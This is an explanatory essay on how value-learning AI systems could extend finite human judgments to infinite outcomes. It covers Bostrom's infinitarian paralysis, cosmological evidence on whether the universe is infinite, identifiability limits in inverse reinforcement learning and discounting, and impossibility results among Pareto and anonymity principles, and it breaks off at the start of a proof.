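# What an aligned AI should do where human values break down over infinite outcomes

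## Value learning and infinite outcomes

Value learning is the attempt to build AI systems that infer what people value from their judgments, choices or feedback, so that the systems can act on it. Infinite ethics is the part of moral philosophy that compares outcomes that contain infinitely many people or last forever. The judgments people can supply are about finite cases, such as which of two treatments is better for a given group of patients over a given number of years. An AI that has to weigh infinite outcomes must extend those judgments to cases nobody has experienced, where principles that are compatible in finite cases begin to conflict.

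### Fitting values to comparisons

Designers turn to value learning because nobody knows how to program human values directly. Petersen (2020) points out in *Machines learning values* that philosophers do not even agree on how to define happiness in other abstract terms, let alone in terms a computer can use.

Suppose a hospital manager has to share a painkiller between two patients, Ann and Ben, and an AI has to learn how the manager weighs them. Each outcome is a pair of numbers, Ann's hours of relief and Ben's. A utility function assigns every outcome a number, higher for better outcomes, and the AI's designers assume that the manager's has the form U = a × (Ann's hours) + b × (Ben's hours). The manager prefers (3, 0) to (0, 2), so 3a > 2b, and prefers (0, 3) to (2, 0), so 3b > 2a. The ratio a/b must therefore lie between 2/3 and 3/2. If the manager then calls (1, 0) and (0, 1) equally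 good, the AI can set both weights to 1 and predict preferences it hasn't asked about. For example, it predicts that the manager will prefer (5, 1), which scores 6, to (2, 3), which scores 5.

People's answers are noisy, so in practice the learner looks for the weights that make those answers most likely under a statistical model of choice. A common model gives the chance of choosing one outcome over another as 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is the first outcome's utility minus the second's. That chance is 50% when d is 0, about 73% when d is 1 and about 95% when d is 3.

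Most choices are also gambles. The expected utility of a gamble is the sum of the utilities of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. A drug with an even chance of (4, 4), worth 8, and (0, 0), worth 0, has an expected utility of 4, so a certain (3, 2), worth 5, is the better choice. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences among gambles meet four conditions chooses as if maximizing the expected value of some utility function. Completeness means that the person can rank any two gambles or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Independence means that mixing the same third gamble into two others, in the same proportion, doesn't change which the person prefers. Continuity means that no outcome is so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs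 everything else. Infinite outcomes most obviously threaten completeness and continuity.

A more cautious learner considers many candidate utility functions at once. One design that Petersen describes might put 3% confidence in one function, 17% in another, and so on. It would act on the weighted average and adjust the weights as it learns. It needs a fixed standard for what counts as evidence, such as "do what humans would find most rewarding", and has to infer what that is from human behaviour (an approach known as inverse reinforcement learning). Petersen concedes that much of the difficulty then lies in specifying the standard. This is a serious problem for infinite outcomes, because no human behaviour obviously bears on them.

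### Extrapolated preferences

People's requests are often a poor guide to what they want. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry on the AI alignment website Arbital, gives the example of a friend who asks for orange juice from a refrigerator that holds only lemonade. A helpful person works out that the friend would want lemonade if they knew there was no orange juice, and brings it. Extrapolated preferences extend this reasoning to what people would want if they knew more, reasoned better and had time to reflect.

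The best-known proposal of this kind is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so in the sense that matters Fred wants box B. Yudkowsky's AI would estimate what humankind as a whole would wish for if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they would like to be and had grown up further together, and it would act where those wishes agree. He names some ways the estimate could go wrong. "Spread" means that the extrapolation is unpredictable, "muddle" means that a person's wishes contradict each other, and "distance" measures how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. The AI should leave options open where humanity's course is unpredictable, and a young system facing too much spread and muddle should call a programmer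 or shut down rather than guess. Arbital describes the scheme as far too hard for anyone's first advanced AI. No one knows whether people's extrapolated views about infinite outcomes would converge.

### Worlds, locations and streams

An infinite world is a possible outcome containing infinitely many bearers of value, called locations. In *Infinite Ethics* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists experiences, acts, persons, lives and regions of space-time as candidates for locations. If the locations are numbered, the infinite list of their welfare levels, in order, is called a utility stream. Bostrom's simplest example compares the stream 2, 2, 2, … with 1, 1, 1, …. The locations might be the days of one immortal person or the whole lives of infinitely many people. Either way, the first stream looks better because it has more welfare at every location.

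A decision-maker would like a complete ranking, a consistent ordering in which, for any two outcomes, one is better or they are equally good. Two outcomes are incomparable when neither is better and they are not equally good. No outcomes were incomparable in the hospital, because every outcome received an ordinary number, and of any two ordinary numbers, one is larger or they are equal. But the infinite streams 2, 2, 2, … and 1, 1, 1, … both add up to infinity, so adding ranks them as equal, although the first is plainly better.

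Values at infinitely many locations can have a finite total, as when 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … add up to 1. Bostrom therefore uses a threshold to define the problematic case. He calls a world "canonically infinite" if, for some fixed positive amount, infinitely many things in it are at least that good and infinitely many are at least that bad. A world with infinitely many ordinary happy lives and infinitely many ordinary miserable ones qualifies.

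### Whether the actual world is infinite

Bostrom wrote in 2011 that cosmological evidence made an infinite world probable, though he called cosmology's conclusions tentative. Measurements from 2026 leave the question more open than "probable" suggests.

Cosmologists describe the large-scale curvature of space with a parameter, Ω_K. A negative value means space is closed, so it curves back on itself like the surface of a ball and is finite. Zero means it is flat and a positive value means it is open, and in the simplest models flat and open spaces are infinite. *DESI DR2 Results IV* (2026) combines maps of distant galaxies and gas with the cosmic microwave background, the oldest light in the universe, and estimates Ω_K at 0.0021 ± 0.0011. That is about two sigma from flat, on the open side. If space were flat, chance alone would produce a gap this large roughly one time in twenty.

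Turner, Dhawan and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing the spatially flat Universe*, used only exploding stars and galaxy surveys, without the ancient light. They found much larger values, between 0.22 and 0.33 depending on the sample of stars, but the error bars were about a hundred times wider, so flat space was again about two sigma away. Their three main estimates share the same galaxy data, so they are not independent hints, and one turned negative when the nearer stars were dropped. Earlier data from the Planck satellite, taken alone, pointed the opposite way, favouring a closed and therefore finite universe at more than three sigma. *Intertwined Constraints in Extended Cosmologies* (2026), however, treats that result as the historical outlier among probes that mostly agree with flatness.

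Even a firm measurement of flatness would not show that space is infinite. Copi, Mihaylov and colleagues (2026), in *The Topology of the Universe*, call that inference a long-standing misconception. A flat space can wrap around, so that a traveller who kept going straight would come back to the start, and such a space can have a finite volume. Open spaces can also wrap around and be finite. In a small enough wrapped universe, the cosmic microwave background would show matching circles in different parts of the sky. Astronomers have looked and found none, so any loop through our position must be at least about 98.5% as long as the diameter of the sphere from which that light reaches us. Loops elsewhere could be shorter. The searches have excluded only some shapes and sizes, and a finite universe many times larger than the visible part could look just like an infinite one from here.

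It is also uncertain whether the future is endless. The standard model predicts that the universe will expand forever and end in a "Big Freeze", but the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) adds that dark energy, which drives the expansion, is not yet understood well enough to be sure. In the simplest scenarios of *The Lifespan of our Universe* (2025), the universe lasts forever if the cosmological constant (the energy of empty space) is zero or positive, and collapses in a "Big Crunch" if it is negative. Since 2024, galaxy and supernova surveys have hinted that dark energy changes over time. Revised supernova data weakened the hint from 4.2 sigma to between 3.2 and 3.4, according to *ΛCDM in a courtroom* (2026), and *SPT-3G D1* (2026), which uses data from the South Pole Telescope, puts it between 2.5 and 3.3, depending on the supernova sample. Even if dark energy does change, the universe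 need not collapse, and Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, calls the Big Crunch a remote possibility. Endless time matters to ethics only if good or bad things keep happening in it, and it is far from obvious that they would after all the stars have burned out.

Eternal inflation is a more speculative route to infinity. Inflation is the burst of rapid expansion at the start of our region, and *Eternal inflation near inflection points* (2025) defines it as eternal if some part of the universe is still inflating at any given time, however late. Physicists disagree about whether this can happen. The *Hitchhiker's Guide to the Swampland* (2025) reports an argument by Tom Banks that eternal inflation contradicts quantum gravity, and also describes concrete models in which it occurs.

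So the evidence is compatible with an infinite world but does not establish one. Compatibility is enough for Bostrom's argument. Let p be the AI's credence, its degree of belief, that the world contains an infinite amount of good. The expected amount of good is at least p times infinity, which is infinite whether p is one half or one in a billion. An AI could avoid this infinite expectation only by setting p to exactly zero, which would be a strange choice given the current measurements. Under the ordinary rule for updating beliefs, a credence of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence, so such an AI could never learn that it was wrong.

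The same multiplication applies to an act's possible outcomes. Known physics seems to limit the effects of any act to a finite region, because nothing travels faster than light, but an AI should not be certain that known physics is complete. Any non-zero credence that an act produces an infinite good gives the act an infinite expected value. This can lead to fanaticism, the readiness to accept any finite loss for a tiny probability of a large enough good. Some decision theories increase this risk by treating one agent's choice as evidence about what infinitely many similar agents do.

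### Infinitarian paralysis

An infinite world creates a problem even for an agent whose actions have only finite effects. Suppose an AI can save a million lives by distributing a vaccine in a canonically infinite world. Cardinal arithmetic, the standard way to count infinite collections, treats two collections as equal in size if their members can be paired one to one. If we remove the first million numbers from the list 1, 2, 3, …, the remainder can still be paired with the full list, with 1,000,001 paired with 1, 1,000,002 with 2, and so on. Adding or removing a million lives therefore doesn't change an infinite total, so the world contains the same total good and the same total bad whether or not the AI distributes the vaccine.

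Subtracting the bad from the good does not help when both are infinite. Pairing every unit of good with a unit of bad leaves nothing, but pairing only every second unit of good with a unit of bad leaves infinitely many units of good. Cardinal arithmetic provides no basis for choosing between these answers. Computers have a similar problem. In standard floating-point arithmetic, infinity plus a million is infinity, and infinity minus infinity gives a special value meaning "not a number", which is neither greater nor less than anything. A program that ranked its options by such totals would find no best act, and its choice would depend on how somebody had coded the tie-break.

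Bostrom calls the result infinitarian paralysis. If an act is right because of the total value it produces, and no act changes the total, then ending a famine is no better than starting one. He considers this as clear a reductio as a moral theory could face. The ordinary version of the theory fails even the most lenient standard he describes, which is that a theory should not give perverse advice in the situations people are most likely to face. The world might be infinite whatever choice someone is making, so the problem is not limited to fantastical cases.

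An AI can compare options by the change they make, rather than by their totals, as long as they differ by a finite amount. The vaccine adds a million lives, and that is reason enough to choose it. This is not enough when the options differ at infinitely many locations. Going from the stream 2, 2, 2, 2, … to 3, 1, 3, 1, … produces the changes +1, −1, +1, −1, …, whose running total alternates between 1 and 0 forever, so the AI still needs a rule for adding them up.

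Infinite populations also cause trouble for theories that don't simply add up welfare. Average utilitarianism ranks outcomes by welfare per person, which can stay finite even when the total is infinite. But raising one person's welfare by 10 units in a population of N raises the average by 10/N, which shrinks towards zero as N grows. In an infinite population, a finite total gain in welfare doesn't change the average. Prioritarian theories give extra weight to gains for the badly off, for instance by adding up the square roots of people's welfare, but this sum is still infinite if infinitely many of its terms exceed some fixed positive amount. A theory that mixes the total and the average has both problems.

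Other mixed theories combine concern for overall welfare with promises, special duties to particular people or limits on what one may do to others. The paralysis is only partial in these theories, because the duties still apply even when the aim of doing more good no longer guides action. Whether what remains is sensible depends on the theory. An AI following one might keep its promises but see no reason to prevent a distant famine. Bostrom attributes the vulnerability to combining two ideas, that consequences determine which acts are right and that the value of a world is something like the sum of its parts. Theories that reject either idea outright avoid this problem.

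An AI that learns from people's preferences might avoid the problem of infinite value in a way that moral theory cannot, because it might find that people want nothing infinitely strongly. People can reject Pascal's wager, which recommends giving up any earthly good for a chance of eternal bliss, by answering that they do not want eternal bliss infinitely strongly. Bostrom notes that someone who thinks a world's value is the aggregate of the value of its parts cannot give this answer about an infinite world. But some people want the world to go as well as possible by this aggregate standard, and an AI that serves them faithfully would face the same problem.

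### Which parts of a theory people must supply

Bostrom divides an aggregative theory into four components, each with a default setting.

| Component | Question it answers | Default setting |
|---|---|---|
| Value rule | Which local things are good or bad, and by how much? | Differs between theories: pleasure, satisfied preferences, virtue |
| Domain rule | Which part of the world counts? | The entire cosmos, all of it equally |
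| Aggregation rule | How do local values combine into a total? | The cardinal sum |
| Selection rule | Which acts are right, given the totals? | Those with the highest expected value |

Value learning mostly concerns the value rule. Researchers ask people which outcomes they prefer and fit the weights to their answers, as the AI did with Ann and Ben. Bostrom finds this component the least promising to change. A canonically infinite world contains infinitely many instances of anything a theory might plausibly value, such as pleasure, friendship or democracy, so an AI could learn the value rule perfectly and still be paralysed.

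The repair has to come from the other three components, and a learner needs people for those too. An AI can learn from physics how far space extends, but not whether strangers beyond the reach of any signal should count. There are many mathematical ways to compare infinite streams, but mathematics alone doesn't determine which to use. A theorem supports expected utility, but it assumes conditions on preferences that infinite goods may violate. Currently, designers usually settle these questions themselves, often without noticing. The hospital manager's answers determined how much Ann's relief weighed against Ben's, but the designers decided that relief adds up across patients and that only two patients counted.

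## Why finite judgments leave infinite comparisons open

An AI could try to learn from people, rather than from its designers, that relief adds up across patients, and for finite outcomes it might succeed. Infinite outcomes are harder because of the kind of judgments people can supply. The argument has three premises:

1. An AI learns from finitely many judgments.
2. Nearly all of those judgments compare finite outcomes, in which finitely many people live for a finite time.
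3. Many different rankings of infinite streams agree with every one of those judgments.

If the premises are true, the judgments don't determine how the AI should rank infinite streams, so something else has to.

The first premise is hard to dispute. The second is limited to "nearly all" because people do make a few judgments about infinite outcomes, such as preferring an endless heaven to an endless hell. The third needs mathematical support. Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009), in *Which consequentialism?*, raised a broader version of the worry for machine ethics: theories that judge acts by their consequences have many "free variables", and people's intuitions conflict about how to set them.

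### Extending the total

Suppose, generously, that people's judgments about finite outcomes are perfectly consistent and that the AI has found the rule behind them: the outcome with the larger total is better. We can write any finite outcome as a stream that is zero from some point on, so Ann's 3 hours and Ben's 0 become 3, 0, 0, 0, …. The AI now has to compare two streams that never settle at zero:

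- x = 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …
- y = 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …

One way to extend the rule is to adopt full anonymity, the principle that reshuffling welfare among locations, even infinitely many, never changes an outcome's value. Swapping location 1 with 2, 3 with 4 and so on turns x into y, so under full anonymity they are equally good. This is consistent with everything the AI has learned, because reshuffling a finite outcome never changes its total.

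Overtaking gives a different result. It ranks one stream above another when the first stream's running total stays ahead from some point on. The running totals of x are 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, … and those of y are 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, …, so x is ahead at every odd step and level at every even one. Under the strict version of the rule, x and y are incomparable, because x never stays ahead and the totals never stay level. For finite outcomes, the running total eventually stops changing, so overtaking ranks them the same way the ordinary total does.

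A third extension multiplies the welfare at successive locations by 1, d, d², d³ and so on, for some d slightly below 1. It then adds up the results and lets d approach 1. The sum is 1/(1 − d²) for x and d/(1 − d²) for y, so x is ahead by 1/(1 + d). This lead is 0.526 when d is 0.9, 0.503 when d is 0.99, and one half in the limit. This rule also matches the ordinary total on finite outcomes, because each discounted sum approaches the plain sum as d approaches 1.

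If the AI instead swaps each odd location with the next even one before discounting, y is better by one half, and finite totals are again unaffected. So all four possible verdicts (x is better, y is better, they are equal, they are incomparable) fit the judgments people have made about finite outcomes. More such judgments would not help, because these extensions agree on every finite outcome.

An AI that gives every outcome a single number, as the one at the hospital did, assumes that any two outcomes can be compared. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) criticize this assumption, called completeness, in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* and suggest alternatives, such as giving each outcome a range of values. An AI built that way could represent people's preferences as incomplete, but it would still need some reason to think that they leave x and y incomparable.

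### Discounting that no question reveals

Judgments about time leave a similar gap. Suppose one AI adds up welfare without discounting, while another multiplies welfare by 0.999 for each step of delay. Both must choose between 1 unit now and 2 units after n steps. The undiscounting AI always waits. The discounting AI waits while 2 × 0.999ⁿ is greater than 1, which holds for delays of up to 692 steps. If a step is a day, the two AIs make the same choice for every delay up to almost two years.

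The two AIs choose differently when offered either 1001 units at once or 1 unit at every step forever. The discounted value of the endless stream is 1/(1 − 0.999) = 1000, so the discounting AI takes the 1001 units. The undiscounting AI takes the stream because its total is infinite.

Asking about longer delays would reveal a discount factor of 0.999, but not one closer to 1. With a factor of 0.999999, the two AIs agree on delays of up to 693,146 steps, which is about 1,900 years if a step is a day. In general, for any finite list of finite outcomes whose undiscounted totals differ, some factor below 1 ranks the outcomes in the same order as those totals, because discounted totals approach undiscounted ones as the factor approaches 1. But whatever that factor d is, an AI that uses it will prefer an immediate gain of more than 1/(1 − d) to the endless stream.

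People may report exact indifference between 1 unit today and 1 unit tomorrow, which only the undiscounted rule respects, but their answers are too noisy to rule out slight discounting. Under the statistical model of choice used for the hospital manager, a person who discounts by a factor of 0.999 per day picks today's unit 50.025% of the time, and it would take millions of answers to tell that apart from an even split.

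The form of discounting matters too. Hyperbolic discounting gives welfare at time t a weight of 1/(1 + kt), which falls by a smaller percentage with each step. With k = 0.001, a hyperbolic discounter prefers 2 units later to 1 now for every delay up to 999 steps, so it agrees with both AIs on delays up to 692. But the hyperbolic weights add up to infinity, so this discounter takes the endless stream.

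Economists cannot infer the discount factor from people's choices alone, even in much simpler settings. Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2025), in *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function*, explain that most studies fix it between 0.9 and 0.99, while studies that estimate it often find lower values. Their method adds assumptions from economic theory. They applied it to the crops that farmers in Story County, Iowa, planted between 2012 and 2023. For farmers who planted corn after corn about 40% of the time, assuming that payoffs rise with market profitability narrowed the yearly factor to between 0.681 and 0.848. That is progress, but a payoff ten years away still counts for 2% of its face value at one end of the range and 19% at the other.

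Hao and colleagues also require the discount factor to be at least 0 and less than 1. This is standard because it keeps the sums finite, but it excludes undiscounted value before any data come in. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2018) uses a different kind of assumption, that certain payoffs are the same in two situations. This narrows the discount factor to a finite set of candidates, but only if one sets aside values near 1, where an endless future matters most.

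Hyperbolic discounting makes the problem worse. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that it fits human behaviour better than discounting by a constant factor. They prove that observing people who discount hyperbolically does not, in general, reveal enough about their preferences to identify the best course of action, even with unlimited data. Most of their results assume a process that is certain to end, because otherwise the hyperbolically discounted sums can be infinite.

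### What behaviour reveals about rewards

Suppose the AI somehow knew the correct discount factor. It would still have to infer the rewards, the numbers that measure how good each step is for the person. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, sets out the main theorem on this, which goes back to work by the economists Magnac and Thesmar in 2002. Let r(s, a) be the reward for taking action a in situation s, let s′ be the situation that follows, and let β be the discount factor. Choose any bounded function Φ that assigns a number to each situation. Then the altered reward

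r(s, a) + Φ(s) − β × (expected value of Φ(s′))

leads to exactly the same behaviour as r. The theorem also has a converse: if two rewards lead to the same behaviour, they differ by a term of this form. No amount of data can tell them apart.

For example, suppose a nurse can work on ward A or ward B, doesn't care which, and discounts by 0.9. The true reward is 0 everywhere, but we alter it using a Φ of 10 for ward A and 0 for ward B. Under the altered reward, each step spent on A gives 10 − 9 = 1 if the nurse stays there and 10 if the nurse moves to B. Staying on B gives 0, and moving from B to A gives −9. A nurse who starts on A and stays forever gets 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, while one who leaves at once gets 10 and then nothing. Every other plan that starts on A is also worth 10, so the altered reward gives the nurse no reason to prefer either ward, and it fits the nurse's behaviour perfectly.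 But an AI that learned the altered reward and then planned for an endless future without discounting would find that staying on A has infinite value, and would keep the nurse there forever.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys the case where the researcher knows less. With ten situations and two actions, behaviour supplies ten independent numbers, the probability of the first action in each situation. The researcher must find twenty rewards, the discount factor and the person's beliefs about what each action will lead to. Economists often close the gap by assuming they know the reward of one action in each situation. Kang describes this as a normalization that doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", because a wrong choice can fit the observed behaviour perfectly and still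 give wrong predictions once the environment changes, and an infinite future would be a very large change.

One remedy is to observe the same person in two environments. Rawat and Rust report that this identifies the rewards up to a constant if the environments work differently enough. The constant doesn't affect comparisons between lives of equal length, since adding 0.001 to every step raises all their totals equally. Without discounting, though, it matters when one life ends and the other doesn't. If the steps are otherwise neutral, adding 0.001 to each makes the endless life infinitely good, and subtracting 0.001 makes it infinitely bad. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) offers another remedy, which is to observe several experts who share a reward function but plan different distances ahead.

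Asking people to compare outcomes directly, as the AI did with the hospital manager, also has a limit. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), such comparisons identify differences in reward only over the range of cases they cover. For nearly all human judgments, that range is finite.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, accept that many rewards will fit and ask how to act anyway. They note that most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward from this "feasible set" and treat it as the true one. They instead choose the option whose worst possible loss across the set is smallest. This is sensible in their setting, where every task has a fixed number of steps and every reward lies between 0 and 1, but it works less well when the stakes can be infinite. Suppose the AI is unsure whether to discount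 by 0.999 or not at all. Taking the endless stream instead of the 1001 units loses 1 unit if discounting is right, while taking the 1001 units loses an infinite amount if discounting is wrong. The worst-case rule therefore picks the stream, and would pick it over any finite immediate gain.

### The comparison with ordinary induction

All learning goes beyond its data. Scientists make good predictions even though infinitely many curves pass through any five points, so a reader could reasonably ask why infinite outcomes should be a special problem.

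Finite judgments leave infinite comparisons open partly because no one can ever see how a whole infinite stream turns out and report back. Route recommendations do get this feedback. Rawat and Rust describe a project that fitted a 360-million-parameter model of drivers' preferences to 110 million trips recorded by Google Maps. The model improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. Many other rewards would have fitted the trips equally well, but this did little harm, because new trips resemble old ones and bad recommendations eventually show up in the data.

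An AI could also prefer simpler rules, as scientists prefer simpler theories, but simplicity does not obviously favour full anonymity, overtaking or the limit of discounted sums, since each takes about a sentence to state. In practice, the AI's training would probably determine which rule it uses without anyone having chosen it.

Training a language model on a narrow set of moral examples can change its behaviour and moral outlook more broadly. In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a small model further on 1,000 examples. Half were ordinary helpful answers. The other half answered requests from a single category, harassment or illegal acts, and a larger model had revised them to fit one of four ethical constitutions. The trained models became safer on a broad range of requests, including types that the researchers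 had removed from the training data, and tended to endorse the general moral outlook of their constitution. For example, a model whose only moral examples were consequentialist answers to one type of request agreed more with consequentialist beliefs than with deontological ones, which put moral rules before consequences. How well the training carried over varied between constitutions. The researchers explain the results by proposing that further training brings out characters the model had already learned from its original text. If they are right, an AI's view of infinite streams might depend on what its training text happened to contain, which is no reason to think the view is correct.

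### The appeal to continuity

A mathematician might reply that infinite streams are limits of finite ones, so continuity should extend people's judgments about finite streams to infinite ones. A sequence of streams converges location by location if the welfare at each location approaches a final value. Continuity requires that if each Aₙ is at least as good as Bₙ, and the As converge to A and the Bs to B, then A is at least as good as B. This condition applies to outcomes, whereas the continuity condition in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem applies to gambles.

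This condition lets us compare x and y. If we cut x off after 2n places and y after 2n + 2, and fill the rest with zeros, the totals are n and n + 1. y's piece is better for every n, so in the limit y is at least as good as x. Cutting y shorter than x gives the reverse, so the two are equally good. Unfortunately, the same method implies that 2, 2, 2, … and 1, 1, 1, … are equally good, because n places of the first and 2n places of the second both add up to 2n.

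One might blame the rule of adding up welfare for this, but the conflict is deeper. Continuity of this kind contradicts two modest principles, whatever people think about totals. Finite anonymity is the principle that swapping the welfare of finitely many locations leaves the value of an outcome unchanged. Strong Pareto is the principle that if one outcome is better at some location and worse at none, it is better overall. The proof is short:

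1. Let eₙ be the stream with 1 unit at location n and 0 everywhere else. Swapping locations 1 and n turns eₙ into e₁, so by finite anonymity every eₙ is exactly as good as e₁.
2. As n grows, the unit moves ever later. Each location is 0 once the unit has passed it, so the streams eₙ converge, location by location, to 0, 0, 0, ….
3. By continuity, 0, 0, 0, … is therefore at least as good as e₁.
4. But e₁ is better than 0, 0, 0, … at location 1 and worse nowhere, so by strong Pareto it is better overall. This is a contradiction.

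With only finitely many locations, there would eventually be nowhere left to move the unit, so people can hold all three principles in everyday cases without trouble.

One way to keep continuity is to give up finite anonymity. Discounting by a fixed factor does this, because a unit is worth less the later it comes, and its value approaches zero. Another option is to weaken continuity, so that two streams count as close only if they are close at every location at once. That blocks the proof, because eₙ always differs from the zero stream by a full unit somewhere. But continuity then can't extend judgments about finite outcomes to x, as the mathematician wanted. Any finite outcome differs from x by a full unit at some later odd location, so no sequence of finite outcomes gets close to x.

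### Judging infinite cases directly

People can also judge some infinite outcomes directly, without reasoning from finite ones. Almost everyone would readily choose an endless heaven over an endless hell, and such judgments are evidence. For example, the judgment that 2, 2, 2, … is better than 1, 1, 1, … counts against comparing outcomes by their cardinal sums, which are equal in this case.

People's clearest judgments tend to concern cases where the rival rules agree, so they do little to decide between the rules. Suppose heaven has value +1 at every location and hell has −1. Heaven's running total is always higher, and so is its discounted sum. No reshuffling turns one into the other, so a fully anonymous rule can rank heaven higher too. The rules disagree about pairs like x and y, but few people probably have a firm opinion about those. People also couldn't go through the difficult cases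 one at a time, because there are as many infinite streams of 0s and 1s as there are real numbers.

A general principle, such as "it never matters who gets the benefit", covers infinitely many cases. But people who accept such a principle have usually tested it only on finite examples, and might reject it after learning what it implies for infinite ones. They may also form new judgments about both principles and particular cases as they reflect.

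### Surveys about large populations

Some evidence about how people judge whole populations also suggests caution about their judgments of infinite ones. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments with 5,776 participants. In one, participants imagined a world of 1,000 people, some of whom always felt as if they were falling in love, while the rest always felt as if they were being tortured. They then said what percentage would need to be happy for it to be better that the world existed. Among the 474 who passed the attention checks, the average answer was about 75%, and it was almost the same when the question was about the share of happy time within each person's life.

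This doesn't show that people weigh suffering three times as heavily, because torture may be more intense than falling in love. A second experiment, with 356 participants after exclusions, therefore used a scale from −100 (the worst suffering imaginable) to +100 (the greatest bliss imaginable), with −1 and +1 as very mild states.

| Happy people | Unhappy people | Average share of happy people required |
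|---|---|---|
| Extremely happy | Extremely unhappy | 72% |
| Mildly happy | Extremely unhappy | 82% |
| Extremely happy | Mildly unhappy | 62% |
| Mildly happy | Mildly unhappy | 65% |

Participants do not seem to have added up happiness and unhappiness. If extreme happiness is close to +100 and mild unhappiness close to −1, one happy person outweighs about a hundred unhappy ones, so a world with 1% happy people would be about neutral. Participants wanted 62% to be happy. With mild happiness and extreme suffering, the total would be neutral at about 99% happy people, but participants wanted 82%. So the assumption that people rank finite outcomes by their totals was indeed generous.

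In later experiments, participants cared about both total and average welfare. They even judged it better to add suffering people to a miserable world if this raised the average, though prompting them to reflect strengthened their preference for the better total. Answers also depend on how the question is framed. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* cites a version in which people decided whether to push a button that would create a new world. On average they wanted roughly 100 happy people for every unhappy one, compared with about three in the world of 1,000. David Reinstein, summing up two expert evaluations for The Unjournal, calls the research a strong start that needs follow-up before anyone can be confident about what people in general think.

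Larger numbers don't make the answers clearer. Caviola and colleagues describe a 2017 study by the economist Dean Spears, in which people compared a population of "10 billion" with one of "many more". When all the lives were excellent, 46% thought the larger population was better, and when they were merely good, 35% did. When the lives were bad, 69% preferred the smaller population. Worries about overpopulation probably affected the answers, and "many more" is vague. An older study found that people would pay roughly the same to help 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds, at least when they considered each number separately.

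An AI could take the bird result to mean that people think the extra 198,000 birds matter little, or that they fail to picture the numbers and would be embarrassed by their answers. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, stress that inferring values from behaviour always requires a model of how they are related, and that any realistic model will be partly wrong. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that even a preference for simple models can't always separate people's values from their mistakes. The choice matters for infinite outcomes because an AI that took the answers literally might conclude that value levels off as numbers grow, while one that treated them as mistakes might conclude that value grows without limit.

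Even a clear and stable answer might not carry over to infinite worlds. Suppose the AI adopted the 75% threshold and applied it to a world with infinitely many happy people and infinitely many unhappy ones. If it counts three happy people, then one unhappy person, and repeats, the share of happy people approaches 75%. If it counts one happy person, then three unhappy ones, and repeats, the share approaches 25%. Both counts eventually include everyone, and an answer about a world of 1,000 people provides no basis for choosing between them.

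## Helping everyone against treating everyone alike

An AI could try to learn the principles behind people's judgments, such as "it is better to help someone if nobody loses by it", instead of collecting judgments about particular outcomes. But principles that seem almost undeniable contradict each other once there are infinitely many people.

### Four principles and the judgments behind them

Suppose for now that the locations are people and that the outcomes being compared contain the same people. Of the principles below, only permutation invariance is new. Each pair of numbers gives Ann's and Ben's hours of relief.

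| Principle | What it requires | A finite judgment that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Strong Pareto | If one outcome is better for someone and worse for nobody, it is better overall | (3, 2) is better than (3, 1) |
| Finite anonymity | Swapping the welfare of finitely many people leaves the outcome's value unchanged | (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally good |
| Full anonymity | Any reshuffling of welfare, even among infinitely many people, leaves the outcome's value unchanged | (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally good |
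| Permutation invariance | Relabelling the people in two outcomes in the same way leaves their ranking unchanged | (3, 0) is better than (0, 2), and (0, 3) is better than (2, 0) |

The hospital manager gave these answers about (1, 0), (3, 0) and their mirror images. Strong Pareto has even wider support, since hardly anyone would refuse Ann an extra hour of relief that leaves Ben no worse off. Its critics include supporters of the maximin rule, which ranks outcomes by the welfare of the worst-off person and so ranks (1, 3) no higher than (1, 1).

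How much support an AI finds for anonymity depends on whom it observes, and when. Most people show considerable partiality toward relatives and friends, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) points out, even though many regard impartiality as a defining feature of morality. An AI that inferred values from household spending would probably conclude that people reject anonymity. It would find better evidence for anonymity in the judgments people make when they act for strangers, as the manager does.

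Finite cases cannot show which of the three fairness principles people hold. Every reshuffling of a finite population is finite, so finite and full anonymity are equivalent there. Permutation invariance is also equivalent to them if the ranking is complete. Suppose someone ranks (3, 1) above (1, 3). Permutation invariance requires the same ranking after Ann and Ben are swapped in both outcomes, which would put (1, 3) above (3, 1), a contradiction. The opposite ranking fails for the same reason, so a complete ranking must treat the two outcomes as equally good. The same is true of any reshuffling of a finite population, because it is a series of such swaps.

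Finite cases don't show any conflict with strong Pareto either. Reshuffling welfare among finitely many people leaves the total unchanged, so if anyone gains, someone else must lose, and strong Pareto doesn't apply.

### The contradiction

The simplest proof of the conflict goes back to Luc Van Liedekerke in 1995. The people are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and a good life has a value of 1 and a neutral one a value of 0. Every fourth person has a good life in the Sparse world, and every second person does in the Dense world.

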